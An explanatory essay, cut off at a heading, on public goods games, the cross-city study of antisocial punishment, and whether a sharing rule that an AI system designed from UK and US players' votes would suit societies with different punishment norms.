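# Differences in Punishment Norms Across Societies and the Case Against a Single AI-Designed Mechanism

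## What is a public goods game, and what does it mean to design a mechanism for one?

A public goods game is an experiment about paying for something that everyone in a group can use. Each player receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and, in the standard version, divides it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. Economists use the game as a model of paying taxes, voting, recycling, working in a team, managing a shared resource or slowing climate change. In each case the group does best if everybody contributes, but each person does better by letting others contribute instead.

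People play public goods games differently in different places. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) let players in 16 cities pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players in some cities punished almost only low contributors, while players in others also punished high contributors. Later, in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to design a rule for dividing the shared fund that would win the votes of online players in the UK and the USA. These studies raise the question of whether a rule that an AI fitted to one population's votes can serve people who punish differently. To answer it, we have to start with the game's arithmetic, because punishment and sharing rules act on different parts of it.

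### The standard game

Herrmann and colleagues put players in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens, worth real money. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The players decide at the same time, at computers and without knowing who the others are, and then they see what each member of the group contributed. If $c_i$ is the contribution of player $i$, that player earns

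$$20 - c_i + 0.4\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).$$

A player who contributes one token gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back, a loss of 0.6. The other three players also get 0.4 each, so the group receives 1.6 in total, a gain of 0.6. These amounts are the same whatever the others contribute, so a player who cares only about their own earnings should keep every token.

The 0.4 is the game's marginal per capita return, the amount each player gets back from one token put into the fund when it is shared equally. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, define it as the multiplier on the fund divided by the number of players, here 1.6 divided by 4. When the return is below 1, a contributor loses on every token. When it is above 1 divided by the number of players (0.25 in a group of four), the group gains on every token.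 Between those two limits the players face a social dilemma, in which each player's best choice conflicts with the group's.

If all four players contribute everything, the fund holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth keeps 20 tokens and collects 0.4 × 60 = 24 more, for a total of 44, while the three contributors earn 24 each. The fourth player is a free rider, someone who contributes little or nothing and still takes a share of the fund. Contributing everything would have earned this player 32, so free riding earns 12 tokens more, and that difference is the same whatever the others choose. For example, a player who contributes 20 tokens when nobody else contributes ends up with 8 instead of 20.

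In most of these experiments the same four people play several rounds, ten in the version by Herrmann and colleagues. Repetition gives real people a reason to contribute early on, since the others may contribute in return. It should make no difference to players who are purely selfish and know that the others are too. Such players contribute nothing in the last round, because a good reputation can no longer benefit them. They therefore have no reason to contribute in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

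### Adding punishment

Peer punishment adds a second stage to each round. After seeing the contributions, each player may assign up to ten deduction points to each of the others. Each point costs the player who assigns it 1 token and the player who receives it 3 tokens. Players decide at the same time and never learn who punished them.

If the three contributors in the group with one free rider each spend 3 tokens on punishing that player, the free rider receives nine points, loses 27 tokens and falls from 44 to 17. Each contributor falls from 24 to 21. The punishment is a pure waste for the group in that round, because it destroys 36 tokens, exactly the amount the three contributions had added.

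Any benefit from punishment has to come from what the free rider does next. A player who expects nine punishment points every round earns 17 tokens by free riding and 32 by contributing. Five points would be enough to make contributing the better choice, since four only cancel the 12-token advantage of free riding. If the free rider does start to contribute, each of the other three earns 32 tokens in the following round instead of 24, which more than repays the 3 tokens each spent on punishment.

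Someone still has to pay for the points, and each contributor would prefer that the other two did. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) explains that selfish players never punish, because punishing always costs the punisher money. With no punishment to fear, they contribute nothing, just as they would without the second stage. The effect of peer punishment in a real group therefore depends on some people being willing to pay to punish, and on whom they choose to punish.

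The rules do not restrict that choice. Suppose the contributors spend nothing and the free rider spends 9 tokens to assign three punishment points to each contributor. The free rider drops from 44 tokens to 35. Each contributor loses 9 tokens, falling from 24 to 15, which is less than the 20 they started with. A contributor who expects this has a new reason to keep their tokens, in addition to the 0.6 they lose on every token they contribute.

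| What happens in one round | Fourth player | Each of the other three | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| All four contribute everything | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| The fourth player free rides, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| The three contributors each spend 3 tokens on the free rider | 17 | 21 | 80 |
| The free rider spends 3 tokens on each contributor | 35 | 15 | 80 |

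The actions in the last two rows cost the group the same amount of money but push behaviour in opposite directions. If both happened in the same round, the free rider would end with 8 tokens and the contributors with 12 each. All four would have done better if no one had contributed to the fund.

Herrmann and colleagues call the behaviour in the last row antisocial punishment, which is punishing a peer who contributed as much as the punisher or more. A player who gave 5 tokens and punishes one who gave 10 has punished antisocially, even if the other two players gave 20 each, which puts the target below the group's average. Fischer and colleagues also compare the target's contribution with the group's average, and by that measure some deduction points would be classified differently.

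The term "antisocial punishment" describes how the two players' contributions compare, whatever the punisher's motive, though it sounds like a judgment of the punisher. A player who gave 5 tokens may punish one who gave 10 out of resentment, or in the hope of pushing that player up to 20.

### Three ways to change the game

Peer punishment keeps the fund and its equal division but lets every player penalize every other player. The outcome then depends on the habits and expectations that players bring to the game.

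A group can instead leave punishment to a central authority, as states do with courts and police. Fischer and colleagues built a version of this close to the game above. Four players have 20 tokens each, and the return is again 0.4. A fifth person, the authority, cannot contribute but draws the same return from the fund as everyone else. Only the authority can assign deduction points, each of which again takes 3 tokens from the target, so free riders cannot retaliate against contributors. The authority could still punish the wrong people or never punish anyone, and the group would have nobody else to turn to. Fischer and colleagues assigned the role at random to separate the effect of concentrating power from any effect of choosing who holds it. In other experiments, the players elect the punisher or vote on a penalty that then applies automatically.

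The remaining option is to change how the fund is divided. A sharing rule decides what fraction of the fund each player gets, and it can depend on what each player contributed. As Koster and colleagues point out, equal division is one such rule, and with four players and a multiplier of 1.6 it produces the standard game. Another rule pays players in proportion to their contributions. Each contributed token then returns 1.6 tokens to the person who contributed it, so the dilemma disappears. Under this rule, the lone free rider from the earlier example would end the round with 20 tokens and the three contributors with 32 each.

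Proportional payment looks less attractive when players start with different amounts. If one player has 10 tokens, the other three have 2 each, and all of them contribute everything, the fund grows from 16 tokens to 25.6. Proportional payment gives 16 to the rich player and 3.2 to each of the others, so the gap between them widens. A third rule pays players according to the fraction of their own tokens they contribute. All four gave everything, so each gets 6.4. If one of the poorer players instead keeps their 2 tokens, that player gets nothing from the fund and the other three get about 7.5 each. In both cases, the rich player contributes 10 tokens and gets back less than that, so they would do better by contributing nothing.

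A sharing rule can therefore penalize free riders without a punishment stage. It also destroys no tokens, because whatever it withholds from a free rider goes to the other players. In the peer punishment game, each deduction point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target.

The experiment in 16 cities was about peer punishment, but the AI-designed rule is a sharing rule that gives players no deduction points to assign. A city where people often punish contributors might respond to the rule much as London or Chicago would, because nobody could punish a contributor under it. Or the attitudes behind the punishment might affect how much people contribute under the rule or how they vote on it. We can't tell which would happen from the rule's arithmetic, because it is the same in every city.

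### Mechanism, transfer and legitimacy

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), the economist Eric Maskin defines a mechanism as "an institution, procedure, or game for determining outcomes". Auctions and electoral systems are examples. In a public goods game, the mechanism is the set of rules that determines what each player receives based on what the players do, including the rules for sharing and for deduction points.

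Mechanism design means choosing such rules to bring about an outcome that somebody wants. Maskin describes it as the reverse of most economic theory, which starts with an existing institution and predicts its outcomes.

Designing a mechanism is hard because the designer seldom knows what people want, and people may gain by misreporting it. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, give the example of a sealed-bid auction. If the winner pays their own bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than the object is worth to them, but if the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders can do no better than bid their true value. Theorists worked out that rule on paper. For messier problems, researchers have begun to use neural networks to search for a rule by testing many on simulated people and keeping what scores well on a chosen goal. The AI-designed sharing rule was designed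 to win as many votes as possible, so it depended on the players' own preferences. Someone still had to decide whose preferences to use, and Tacchetti and colleagues list the choice of which groups to sample among the method's ethical problems.

Transfer is the question of whether a mechanism fitted to one population works in another and whether people there prefer it. Both parts are factual questions that experiments can answer. The answers can differ, since a rule might keep contributions high among players who would vote to remove it. Tacchetti and colleagues also call a rule "transferred" when it goes from simulated players to new human players under comparable conditions, which is a much smaller step than going from one society to another.

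Legitimacy here means the right of those who set a rule to apply it to the people it governs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this normative sense, in which an authority must actually hold the right to rule, from a descriptive sense, in which an authority is legitimate if people believe it is. In the normative sense, a ruler whom everyone obeys may still lack legitimacy.

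Who gets to choose a mechanism depends on the setting, as Maskin notes. A seller usually picks the format of an auction, the framers of a constitution often fix the voting system, and a home buyer and a builder negotiate their contract. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses, and the players have agreed to take part. Outside the laboratory, a sharing rule might raise contributions in a city whose people never agreed to it, and another city might adopt a rule by a fair vote and find that it works badly.

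## How differently did people in 16 cities punish one another?

Before 2008, experimenters in the USA and Western Europe had always found that groups playing this kind of game contributed more once players could pay to punish one another. Nobody had compared the effect systematically across industrial societies. The large cross-cultural studies had mostly used single-round bargaining games in small-scale societies, which cannot show whether cooperation lasts.

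Herrmann and colleagues ran the same repeated game in 16 cities. Players punished free riders to a broadly similar degree in every city. Antisocial punishment varied far more, and in the cities where it was most common, the option to punish did little or nothing to raise contributions.

### The players and the game

All 1,120 participants were undergraduates, and those recruited in each city form a "participant pool." The cities are in 15 countries, which the researchers chose to cover as wide a range of cultural and economic backgrounds as they could.

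*Culture and cooperation* (Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, 2010), a second analysis of the same data, reports that each group of four played ten rounds of the game described above without punishment, and then the same four people played ten more with it. Because punishment always came second, the difference between the two versions includes any effect of restarting the game with the same people. But the order was the same in every city, so it can't easily explain why contributions rose steeply in some cities and not at all in others.

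The researchers chose students to make the pools comparable. The players were close in age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class backgrounds and usually didn't know one another. Comparing students in Zurich with pensioners in Samara would have mixed the effect of the city with the effect of age. The researchers used a questionnaire after the game to adjust for the remaining differences in background.

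Because the participants were all students, a pool does not represent its country. Gächter and colleagues acknowledge that every society contains social groups that may cooperate quite differently, and an all-student sample can't show how large those differences are. "Athens" in these results means 44 students in Athens. The pools range from 40 players in Melbourne to 152 in Samara. The main tests count each group of four as one observation, because people who react to one another for 20 rounds don't behave independently. Athens supplies 11 of the 280 groups and Melbourne 10.

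### Whom the players punished

Herrmann and colleagues found that players in Boston spent an average of 0.96 tokens on punishing someone who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens when the gap was 11 to 20. These averages include players who did not punish.

In an average Boston group, three full contributors who each spent 2.74 tokens punishing a free rider would together take away about 25 tokens, roughly twice the 12 tokens the free rider gained by not contributing. Free riders there had good reason to start contributing.

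The researchers then tested whether pools differed after allowing for the size of the gap, the round and the players' backgrounds. Differences in the punishment of free riders were only weakly significant (p = 0.059), meaning that chance would produce differences at least this large about 6 times in 100 if the pools were alike. For antisocial punishment, the probability was less than 1 in 1,000. Players in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham spent the least on it, and players in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh the most. In some pools, people punished those who had matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as those who had contributed less.

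The antisocial category also includes punishment between players who contributed equal amounts, even if both contributed nothing. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalysed the data by the absolute amount each target had contributed, and found that players who contributed nothing often punished one another, and did so more often than they punished contributors.

Andrews also found that players who contributed more were not punished more in any city. Each additional token contributed was generally associated with 0.05 to 0.10 tokens less punishment, except in Riyadh and Muscat, where there was no significant relationship. So a student in Athens who contributed generously could still expect less punishment than one who contributed nothing. The cities are better described as differing in how much contributing reduced a player's punishment, which was a great deal in Boston and hardly at all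 in Muscat.

The broad pattern holds under a different definition. In *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, Fu and Putterman compared each target's contribution with the group average instead of the punisher's contribution, and called punishment perverse if the target contributed at least the average. Cities with a large share of antisocial punishment also had a large share of perverse punishment (rank correlation 0.93). Average contributions fell as either share rose, though the fit was somewhat closer for antisocial punishment.

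### How much the groups contributed

The table gives the mean contributions, out of a possible 20 tokens, that Herrmann and colleagues report for each pool over ten rounds. The pool sizes come from Gächter and colleagues.

| City | Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 56 | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 68 | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St. Gallen | 96 | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
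| Zurich | 92 | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 56 | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 84 | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 60 | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 40 | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 96 | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 68 | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 152 | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 44 | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 52 | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 64 | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
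| Riyadh | 48 | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 44 | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen, and they declined over the ten rounds almost everywhere. With punishment, contributions held steady or rose, but their levels differed widely. Students in Boston contributed 90% of their tokens, while those in Athens contributed 29%. The gap between the highest and lowest city averages nearly doubled, from 6.6 tokens to 12.3.

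A city's contributions in the first game, without punishment, were a poor predictor of its contributions in the second, with punishment. Melbourne had the lowest contributions in the first game, at 4.9 tokens, but reached 14.1 in the second. Muscat began at 10, above Boston, and stayed at 9.9. Athens was already low in the first game, at 6.4, and punishment didn't raise its contributions, which were 5.7 in the second.

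Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 pools, though the increase was only weakly significant in some of them. In the other five, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Gächter and colleagues combined neighbouring pools to get larger samples, but still found no significant change when they paired Athens with Istanbul or Riyadh with Muscat.

The cities in the USA and Western Europe, where researchers had done most of the earlier work, all gained more than five tokens. So did Melbourne, Seoul and Chengdu, so the division is not simply between the West and everywhere else. Still, anyone who had studied only Boston and Nottingham would have concluded that groups reliably benefit when their members can punish one another.

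### Three correlations with antisocial punishment

Herrmann and colleagues use three rank correlations to relate punishment to contributions. Each compares how the 16 pools rank on two measures. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, the two columns of contributions in the table have a rank correlation of only about 0.3.

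Participant pools that spent more on antisocial punishment made lower average contributions in the punishment game, with few exceptions (rank correlation −0.90).

Low contributions could have had other causes, such as a pool's general reluctance to cooperate. Comparing the two games helps account for this, because the first game measured each pool's contributions without punishment. In pools with more antisocial punishment, contributions tended to rise at a lower rate from the first game to the second, when punishment was available (rank correlation −0.76).

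For each pool, the researchers estimated how much players who had contributed less than their group's average raised their contributions in the next round for each deduction point they received. The estimate was positive in all but one pool, but statistically significant in only 11. It was smallest where antisocial punishment was most common, and the correlation between the two was −0.87.

Fu and Putterman estimated that players punished by someone who had contributed more raised their contributions in the next round by about 1.6 tokens per punishment point in Boston, compared with 0.5 in Athens and 0.4 in Muscat. Part of this increase would have happened anyway, since a group's lowest contributors tend to move up towards the others. After allowing for that tendency, Fu and Putterman still found an increase of 0.9 tokens per point in the eight pools with the least antisocial punishment and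 0.3 in the other eight.

Herrmann and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker response. Low contributors have less reason to change if they expect to be punished for contributing a lot as well. Players may also differ in how ashamed they feel when punished for contributing little. And because punishers stayed anonymous, it was harder in some places than in others to tell what a deduction was for. Fu and Putterman calculate that a low contributor who guessed that the punisher had contributed more would have been right about 90% of the time in the more cooperative pools and about 75% of the time in the less cooperative ones.

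The correlations compare whole cities, but groups within a city differed too. In a regression on 273 groups, Herrmann and colleagues related a group's average contribution in rounds 2 to 10 to its first-round contribution and to the punishment its members handed out. Groups whose average antisocial punishment was one point higher contributed about 2.2 tokens less, or 1.3 tokens less when compared with groups in the same city. Punishment of free riders was associated with contributions about half a token higher in both comparisons. Part of the apparent difference between cities is therefore also a difference between groups of students in the same city.

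None of this establishes that antisocial punishment causes all of the shortfall. The pools that later punished contributors most had already contributed less in the first round of the punishment game, before anyone had been punished (a rank correlation of −0.78). Players may have held back because they expected trouble, or some shared attitude may have produced both the low contributions and the punishment. Members of groups with high contributions may also have punished less because they had little to be angry about.

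### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues looked for an explanation of the pattern outside the laboratory, using two national indicators. The first, norms of civic cooperation, comes from the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to representative samples of residents in many countries. Respondents rate how justifiable it is to evade taxes, claim benefits they have no right to, and dodge fares on public transport, all of which are ways of free riding on a public good. Ratings go from 1 (fully justified) to 10 (never justified), so a high national average indicates strong norms. Scores for the countries in the experiment run from 6.91 to 9.79, almost the whole range found among 81 countries.

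The other indicator is the rule of law, a composite index from World Bank research. It combines many measures of how much people trust and follow a society's rules, including the quality of its courts and police, the enforcement of contracts and the likelihood of crime. The scale runs from −2.5 to 2.5, and the countries in the experiment score between −1.23 and 1.96.

Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that people who find fare dodging inexcusable should be readier to punish a free rider and slower to punish someone who cooperated. People who trust the courts should be less inclined to take private revenge, which the researchers consider a likely motive for much antisocial punishment. The scores did not come from the students, so the researchers assume that the students had absorbed their society's norms and knew how well its institutions worked.

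The regressions use the two indicators to predict how many deduction points a player assigned, holding constant the contributions of everyone in the group, the round and the player's background. Most players assigned no points most of the time, so the regressions are Tobit models, which are designed for outcomes with many zeros. The coefficients describe an underlying inclination to punish, so their signs are easier to interpret than their sizes.

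| Coefficient with both indicators in the model | Punishment of free riders | Antisocial punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of civic cooperation | 0.371 (significant) | −0.740 (significant) |
| Rule of law | 0.067 (not significant) | −0.618 (significant) |

Stronger civic norms were associated with harsher punishment of free riders and milder antisocial punishment (the punishment of contributors). A stronger rule of law was also associated with less antisocial punishment, but had no clear association with the punishment of free riders. Each indicator was still associated with antisocial punishment when the model controlled for the other.

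These regressions are less decisive than they look. The antisocial punishment model uses 19,850 decisions and treats each group of four as independent of the others, but the indicators have only one value per country. Zurich and St. Gallen are both in Switzerland, so each indicator has at most 15 distinct values to explain the behaviour of all 1,120 students. More students in Samara would have improved the estimate of how people there punish, but would not have told us more about the effect of Russia's legal system.

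Even counting 15 countries overstates the separate evidence, because the countries resemble one another in clusters. Gächter and colleagues sort the participant pools into six cultural areas: English-speaking, Protestant European, Orthodox or formerly Communist, southern European, Arabic-speaking and Confucian. With one exception, they found no significant differences in punishment between pools in the same area. Boston, Nottingham and Melbourne are therefore closer to three measurements of one case than to three separate tests of how the rule of law affects punishment.

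Clustering of this kind can produce convincing correlations between unrelated variables. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) demonstrated this in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, using simulated data for 236 nations. They generated two variables with no causal link, but made nearby or culturally related nations similar on both. A standard test should report a false relationship in about 5% of such datasets. Ordinary regressions reported one in up to 77% when nearby nations were strongly similar, and in up to 36% when nations with shared cultural ancestry were. They then reanalysed 12 published correlations involving economic development or cultural values. After they controlled for distance and for relationships between languages, half were compatible with no association.

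The link with civic norms may still be real. Adding controls by default isn't a safe way to test it. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) uses simulations to show that such controls can remove a bias, change nothing or introduce a new bias, depending on what causes what. A sample of 15 countries also supports few controls of any kind.

Many explanations fit the results from these 16 cities. Herrmann and colleagues report that antisocial punishment also varies with several other measures of national culture, including a widely used index of individualism. In a commentary on the study, Herbert Gintis pointed to democracy instead. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment rank high on civil liberties, political rights and press freedom. The article notes that China is an exception, since it scores poorly on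 all three but its students punished contributors relatively little. Wealth, democracy, individualism and trusted courts mostly occur in the same countries, and an experiment that can't assign legal systems to cities at random can't separate their effects. Causation could also run the other way, if people who habitually punish contributors make civic norms and fair courts harder to maintain.

### What Herrmann and colleagues concluded

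Herrmann and colleagues' main conclusion is that opportunities to punish are "socially beneficial only if complemented by strong social norms of cooperation". The five pools with no significant gain are good evidence that the opportunity alone is not enough. The claim that strong norms make punishment beneficial is less secure because it depends on the national correlations.

The results also suggest that informal punishment and the law are complements. Some scholars argue that people's own sanctions substitute for courts and police where these work badly, but peer punishment did least for cooperation in many of the places where the rule of law was weak.

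The researchers see the damage done by antisocial punishment as a further reason why modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state. But no group in the 16 cities played under a central authority, so their case for centralising punishment rests on how badly peers sometimes used it. The experiments didn't test whether students in Athens or Muscat would have contributed more under a central punisher, which could depend on how much they trusted whoever held the power.

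## Why would anyone punish a person who contributes?

Some antisocial punishment occurs between players who both give nothing, which is less strange than the label suggests. But Andrews also found that players who gave 1 to 9 tokens were more willing to punish someone who gave all 20 than players who gave 10 to 19 were, even though the punishers had profited from all 20 tokens. Researchers have proposed several motives for paying to hurt such a person, and what to expect from the same player under other rules depends on the motive.

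### Revenge

If Herrmann and colleagues are right about revenge, free riders who lose tokens in one round guess that high contributors punished them and retaliate in the next. Players would then assign more deduction points to contributors after receiving more themselves, and nobody would punish a contributor in the first round, when there is no earlier punishment to avenge.

Across all 16 cities combined, players punished contributors more when they had received more punishment in the previous round. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (Suleiman and Samid, 2021) compared the estimates city by city. Among the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, the link was statistically significant only in Samara and Seoul. These two cities also had the most players of the eight, so the other samples may have been too small to detect a link. Yet the link was significant in Boston and Nottingham,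 which had 56 players each and where antisocial punishment was rare. Revenge seems to occur in many places, but it does not seem to explain why antisocial punishment differs between Muscat and Boston.

Suleiman and Samid then ran their own experiment with 192 students in Haifa, Israel. The payoffs matched the 16-city game, but the students played six rounds with punishment and then six without. Seventy-two students stayed in the same group of four, while 120 changed groups every round and never met the same person twice. Nobody in a changing group can take revenge on a particular person, so if revenge drives antisocial punishment, there should have been less of it in those groups. Spending on it was about the same (p = 0.11). The points a player had received did not predict how much that player punished contributors in the next round in either arrangement. The comparison between arrangements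 could have missed a moderate difference, because students in a changing-group session all affect one another, so the 120 students amount to only five independent observations.

A further difficulty for the revenge explanation is that some players punished contributors in the first round, though rarely, before anyone had anything to avenge. *Homo homini lupus?*, a review of the possible motives by Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), reports this and describes an experiment by Nikiforakis in which players could punish whoever had just punished them. Antisocial punishment stayed at its usual level, but punishment of free riders fell sharply and contributions fell too, so the fear of revenge may do more harm than revenge itself.

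### Getting ahead

A punisher who spends 1 token gains 2 tokens relative to the target, which someone who cares more about rank than income might find worthwhile. Sylwester and colleagues favour this explanation. They see antisocial punishment as aggression in a competition for status, and expect it to be most common where resources are scarce and rank strongly affects how well people live.

In a group of four, a punisher gains 2 tokens relative to the target but loses 1 relative to each of the two players who stayed out of it, which cancels the gain. A punisher who gave less than the target was already ahead, since someone who gives 5 tokens ends the first stage 10 tokens richer than a group member who gives 15. So envy of the target's earnings in that round can't be the motive, though a wish to extend the lead could be.

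Players who punish to raise their rank should stop when punishing costs them as much as it costs the target. Players in a Swiss experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher did stop, but Egas and Riedl, who recruited Dutch speakers around the world, found only a decline. Antisocial punishment made up 28% of all punishment at the usual price, about 20% when punisher and target lost equal amounts, and 13% when the punisher lost three times as much as the target. Punishing at that last price worsens the punisher's position relative to every other player, so those who did it must have wanted something other than rank. Carpenter found that free riders in the USA ignored the price when they punished contributors. Masclet and colleagues replaced fines with reprimands that took no money from anyone, and players did not direct them at contributors. Sylwester and colleagues, who review all four experiments,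 call the findings mixed but conclude that antisocial punishment probably responds to price more than punishment of free riders does.

Some theorists have asked whether punishing contributors could be advantageous in the long run, using simulated populations in which strategies that earn more become more common. Earlier models had mostly allowed players to punish only free riders. In *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, Rand and Nowak (2011) allowed every kind of punishment in a game that players could decline to join. Selection then favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of assumptions, and punishment no longer raised cooperation. They describe punishment as mostly a self-interested tool against potential competitors.

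Other models produce different results. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, report that antisocial punishment was never advantageous in their simulations unless punishing also brought the punisher some benefit, which they suppose is status. With that benefit included, it spread when groups re-formed every generation and was outcompeted when groups lasted for 30. Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, added a second game in which players contribute to a common pool for punishment, and found that punishment of free riders evolved and supported cooperation. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed all possible strategies and found that coordinated punishment can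 emerge, but that antisocial and opportunistic players limit how long it lasts. These results show which behaviours could survive under given assumptions, but not why a student in Muscat would punish a contributor.

### Resentment of generosity and pressure to conform

Generous people can make others look stingy. Sylwester and colleagues cite an experiment by Parks and Stone in which US participants voted to expel members who contributed a lot to a shared good and used little of it. They also describe the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. In some societies, mostly ones with a strong custom of gift-giving, a few people refused offers of more than half. Refusing 70 out of 100 costs the refuser 70 and the proposer only 30, so a wish to end up with more than the proposer can't explain it. The researchers suggested that people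 did not want to be in the proposer's debt.

Another possibility is that people punish whatever is unusual. If so, antisocial punishment should be highest where most players give little, because generous players are unusual there.

*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earned both players 10 points, and mutual defection earned them nothing. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 and the cooperator lost 10. Participants faced a new partner each round, and after each round they could spend 1 to 3 points to take 10 to 30 from that partner. The researchers told half of the participants that most partners would cooperate and the other half that most would defect, and programmed the partners to match,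 with a 60–40 split. They ran the experiment with 544 people, then repeated it with 495 without letting the partners punish.

Both times, defectors were slightly more likely to punish cooperators when most partners cooperated, the opposite of what pressure to conform would produce. Cooperators also punished defectors in a cooperative majority far more often than defectors punished cooperators in a defecting majority, and this much larger difference also counts against conformity as the main motive. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that being the only one to defect is more embarrassing when cooperation is the norm, and that people take the embarrassment out on the cooperator. That fits resentment of generosity, although they proposed it after the conformity account had failed to predict the result. They also concede that pressure to conform may be stronger in larger groups than between two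 people who meet once.

The 16-city data contain a hint against resentment. Bryson and colleagues report less antisocial punishment in groups where somebody contributed everything.

### Treating strangers as outsiders

Bryson and colleagues interpret that finding in terms of trust. In their view, people everywhere restrain their aggression towards members of their own group, but places differ in whether people see an anonymous fellow student as a member. Where they don't, a large contribution may look like a bid for dominance. If someone gives everything, though, others may take it as a sign that they are among friends.

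To test this, they measured the share of players in each city who gave all 20 tokens in the first round of the game without punishment. This share averaged 20% and varied widely between cities. The share who gave nothing averaged 10% and varied much less. Cities with more full contributors had less antisocial punishment (correlation −0.62), but the share who gave nothing was not significantly related to it. This fits the idea that trust in strangers matters, though a player might also give everything out of generosity or because they expect a return.

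Experiments that make group membership visible partly support this explanation. Sylwester and colleagues describe one in Papua New Guinea in which bystanders could punish someone for how they had divided money. Most antisocial punishment occurred when the person dividing the money came from another social group and the recipient came from the bystander's own. In the Swiss army, belonging to different platoons did not by itself affect antisocial punishment. When the platoons competed, however, soldiers directed most of their punishment at outsiders, whether or not those outsiders had cooperated. The students in the 16 cities had no group labels, so if they saw the other players as outsiders, they must have made that judgement themselves.

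### Pushing contributions higher

A punisher may also want the target to give even more. Bryson and colleagues found cases in which the lowest contributor punished the second lowest, apparently to extract more while continuing to free ride.

Antisocial punishment is a poor way to push contributions up or down. Bryson and colleagues calculate that nearly 80% of players who had not been punished gave the same amount in the next round. After antisocial punishment, only about 40% did, and the rest were about as likely to give less as to give more. After punishment from a higher contributor, about 20% gave the same amount and most of the rest gave more.

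If players punished contributors to make them give more, they should also lose interest in the last round, when there is nothing left to influence. Sylwester and colleagues cite an experiment in which Önes and Putterman grouped together people who had punished antisocially in trial rounds, and these people kept doing so to the end. The reprimand experiment also counts against this motive, because players could have used reprimands to urge contributors to give more but did not.

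### Types of punisher within a city

These accounts all describe people who single out contributors for punishment, but such people are rare. Suleiman and Samid grouped the players in the 16 cities by whom they punished over the ten rounds.

| Percentage of players | Never punished | Punished only free riders | Punished only those who gave as much or more | Punished both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 41 | 45 | 4 | 11 |
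| Chengdu | 9 | 58 | 5 | 27 |
| Samara | 11 | 30 | 5 | 54 |
| Athens | 11 | 23 | 11 | 55 |
| Muscat | 10 | 12 | 15 | 63 |
| All 16 cities | 18 | 40 | 7 | 35 |

Suleiman and Samid call the people in the last column norm-keepers and suggest that they enforce a norm of moderate giving. That would again be enforcing conformity, but to the punisher's own contribution instead of the majority's. The categories are coarse, though, since one stray point in ten rounds is enough to move a player from the second column to the last. Players who always give 20 tokens also never have the opportunity to punish someone who gave more than they did.

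Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni used a statistical model to sort players into types based on each player's 30 punishment decisions. In the published version of *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment* (2020), 17.7% of players never punish, 52.0% punish only free riders and 30.3% punish both free riders and contributors. The working paper of the same title (2019) gives a slightly larger estimate for the last type and breaks it down by cultural area. This type made up 44% to 59% of players in the Orthodox or formerly Communist pools and the Arabic-speaking pools, and 18% to 22% in the English-speaking, Protestant European and Confucian pools. Athens and Istanbul were exceptions, where it made up 24% of players despite heavy antisocial punishment.

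Four players of this type in one group earned an average of 15.0 tokens a round, compared with 25.5 in groups that had none. Each of the four would have had 20 if they had all kept their tokens and not punished one another.

The differences within cities are large. Bruhin and colleagues found that age, sex, social background and cultural area together explained only about a tenth of the variation in players' estimated probability of being the type that punishes both free riders and contributors. From the first five rounds to the last five, 76% of players kept their type, but most of them were people who punished only free riders or nobody. Of the 314 players who began as punishers of both, 153 (49%) were still that type in the last five rounds, while 13% of the other players had switched to it.

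### Preference, belief or habit

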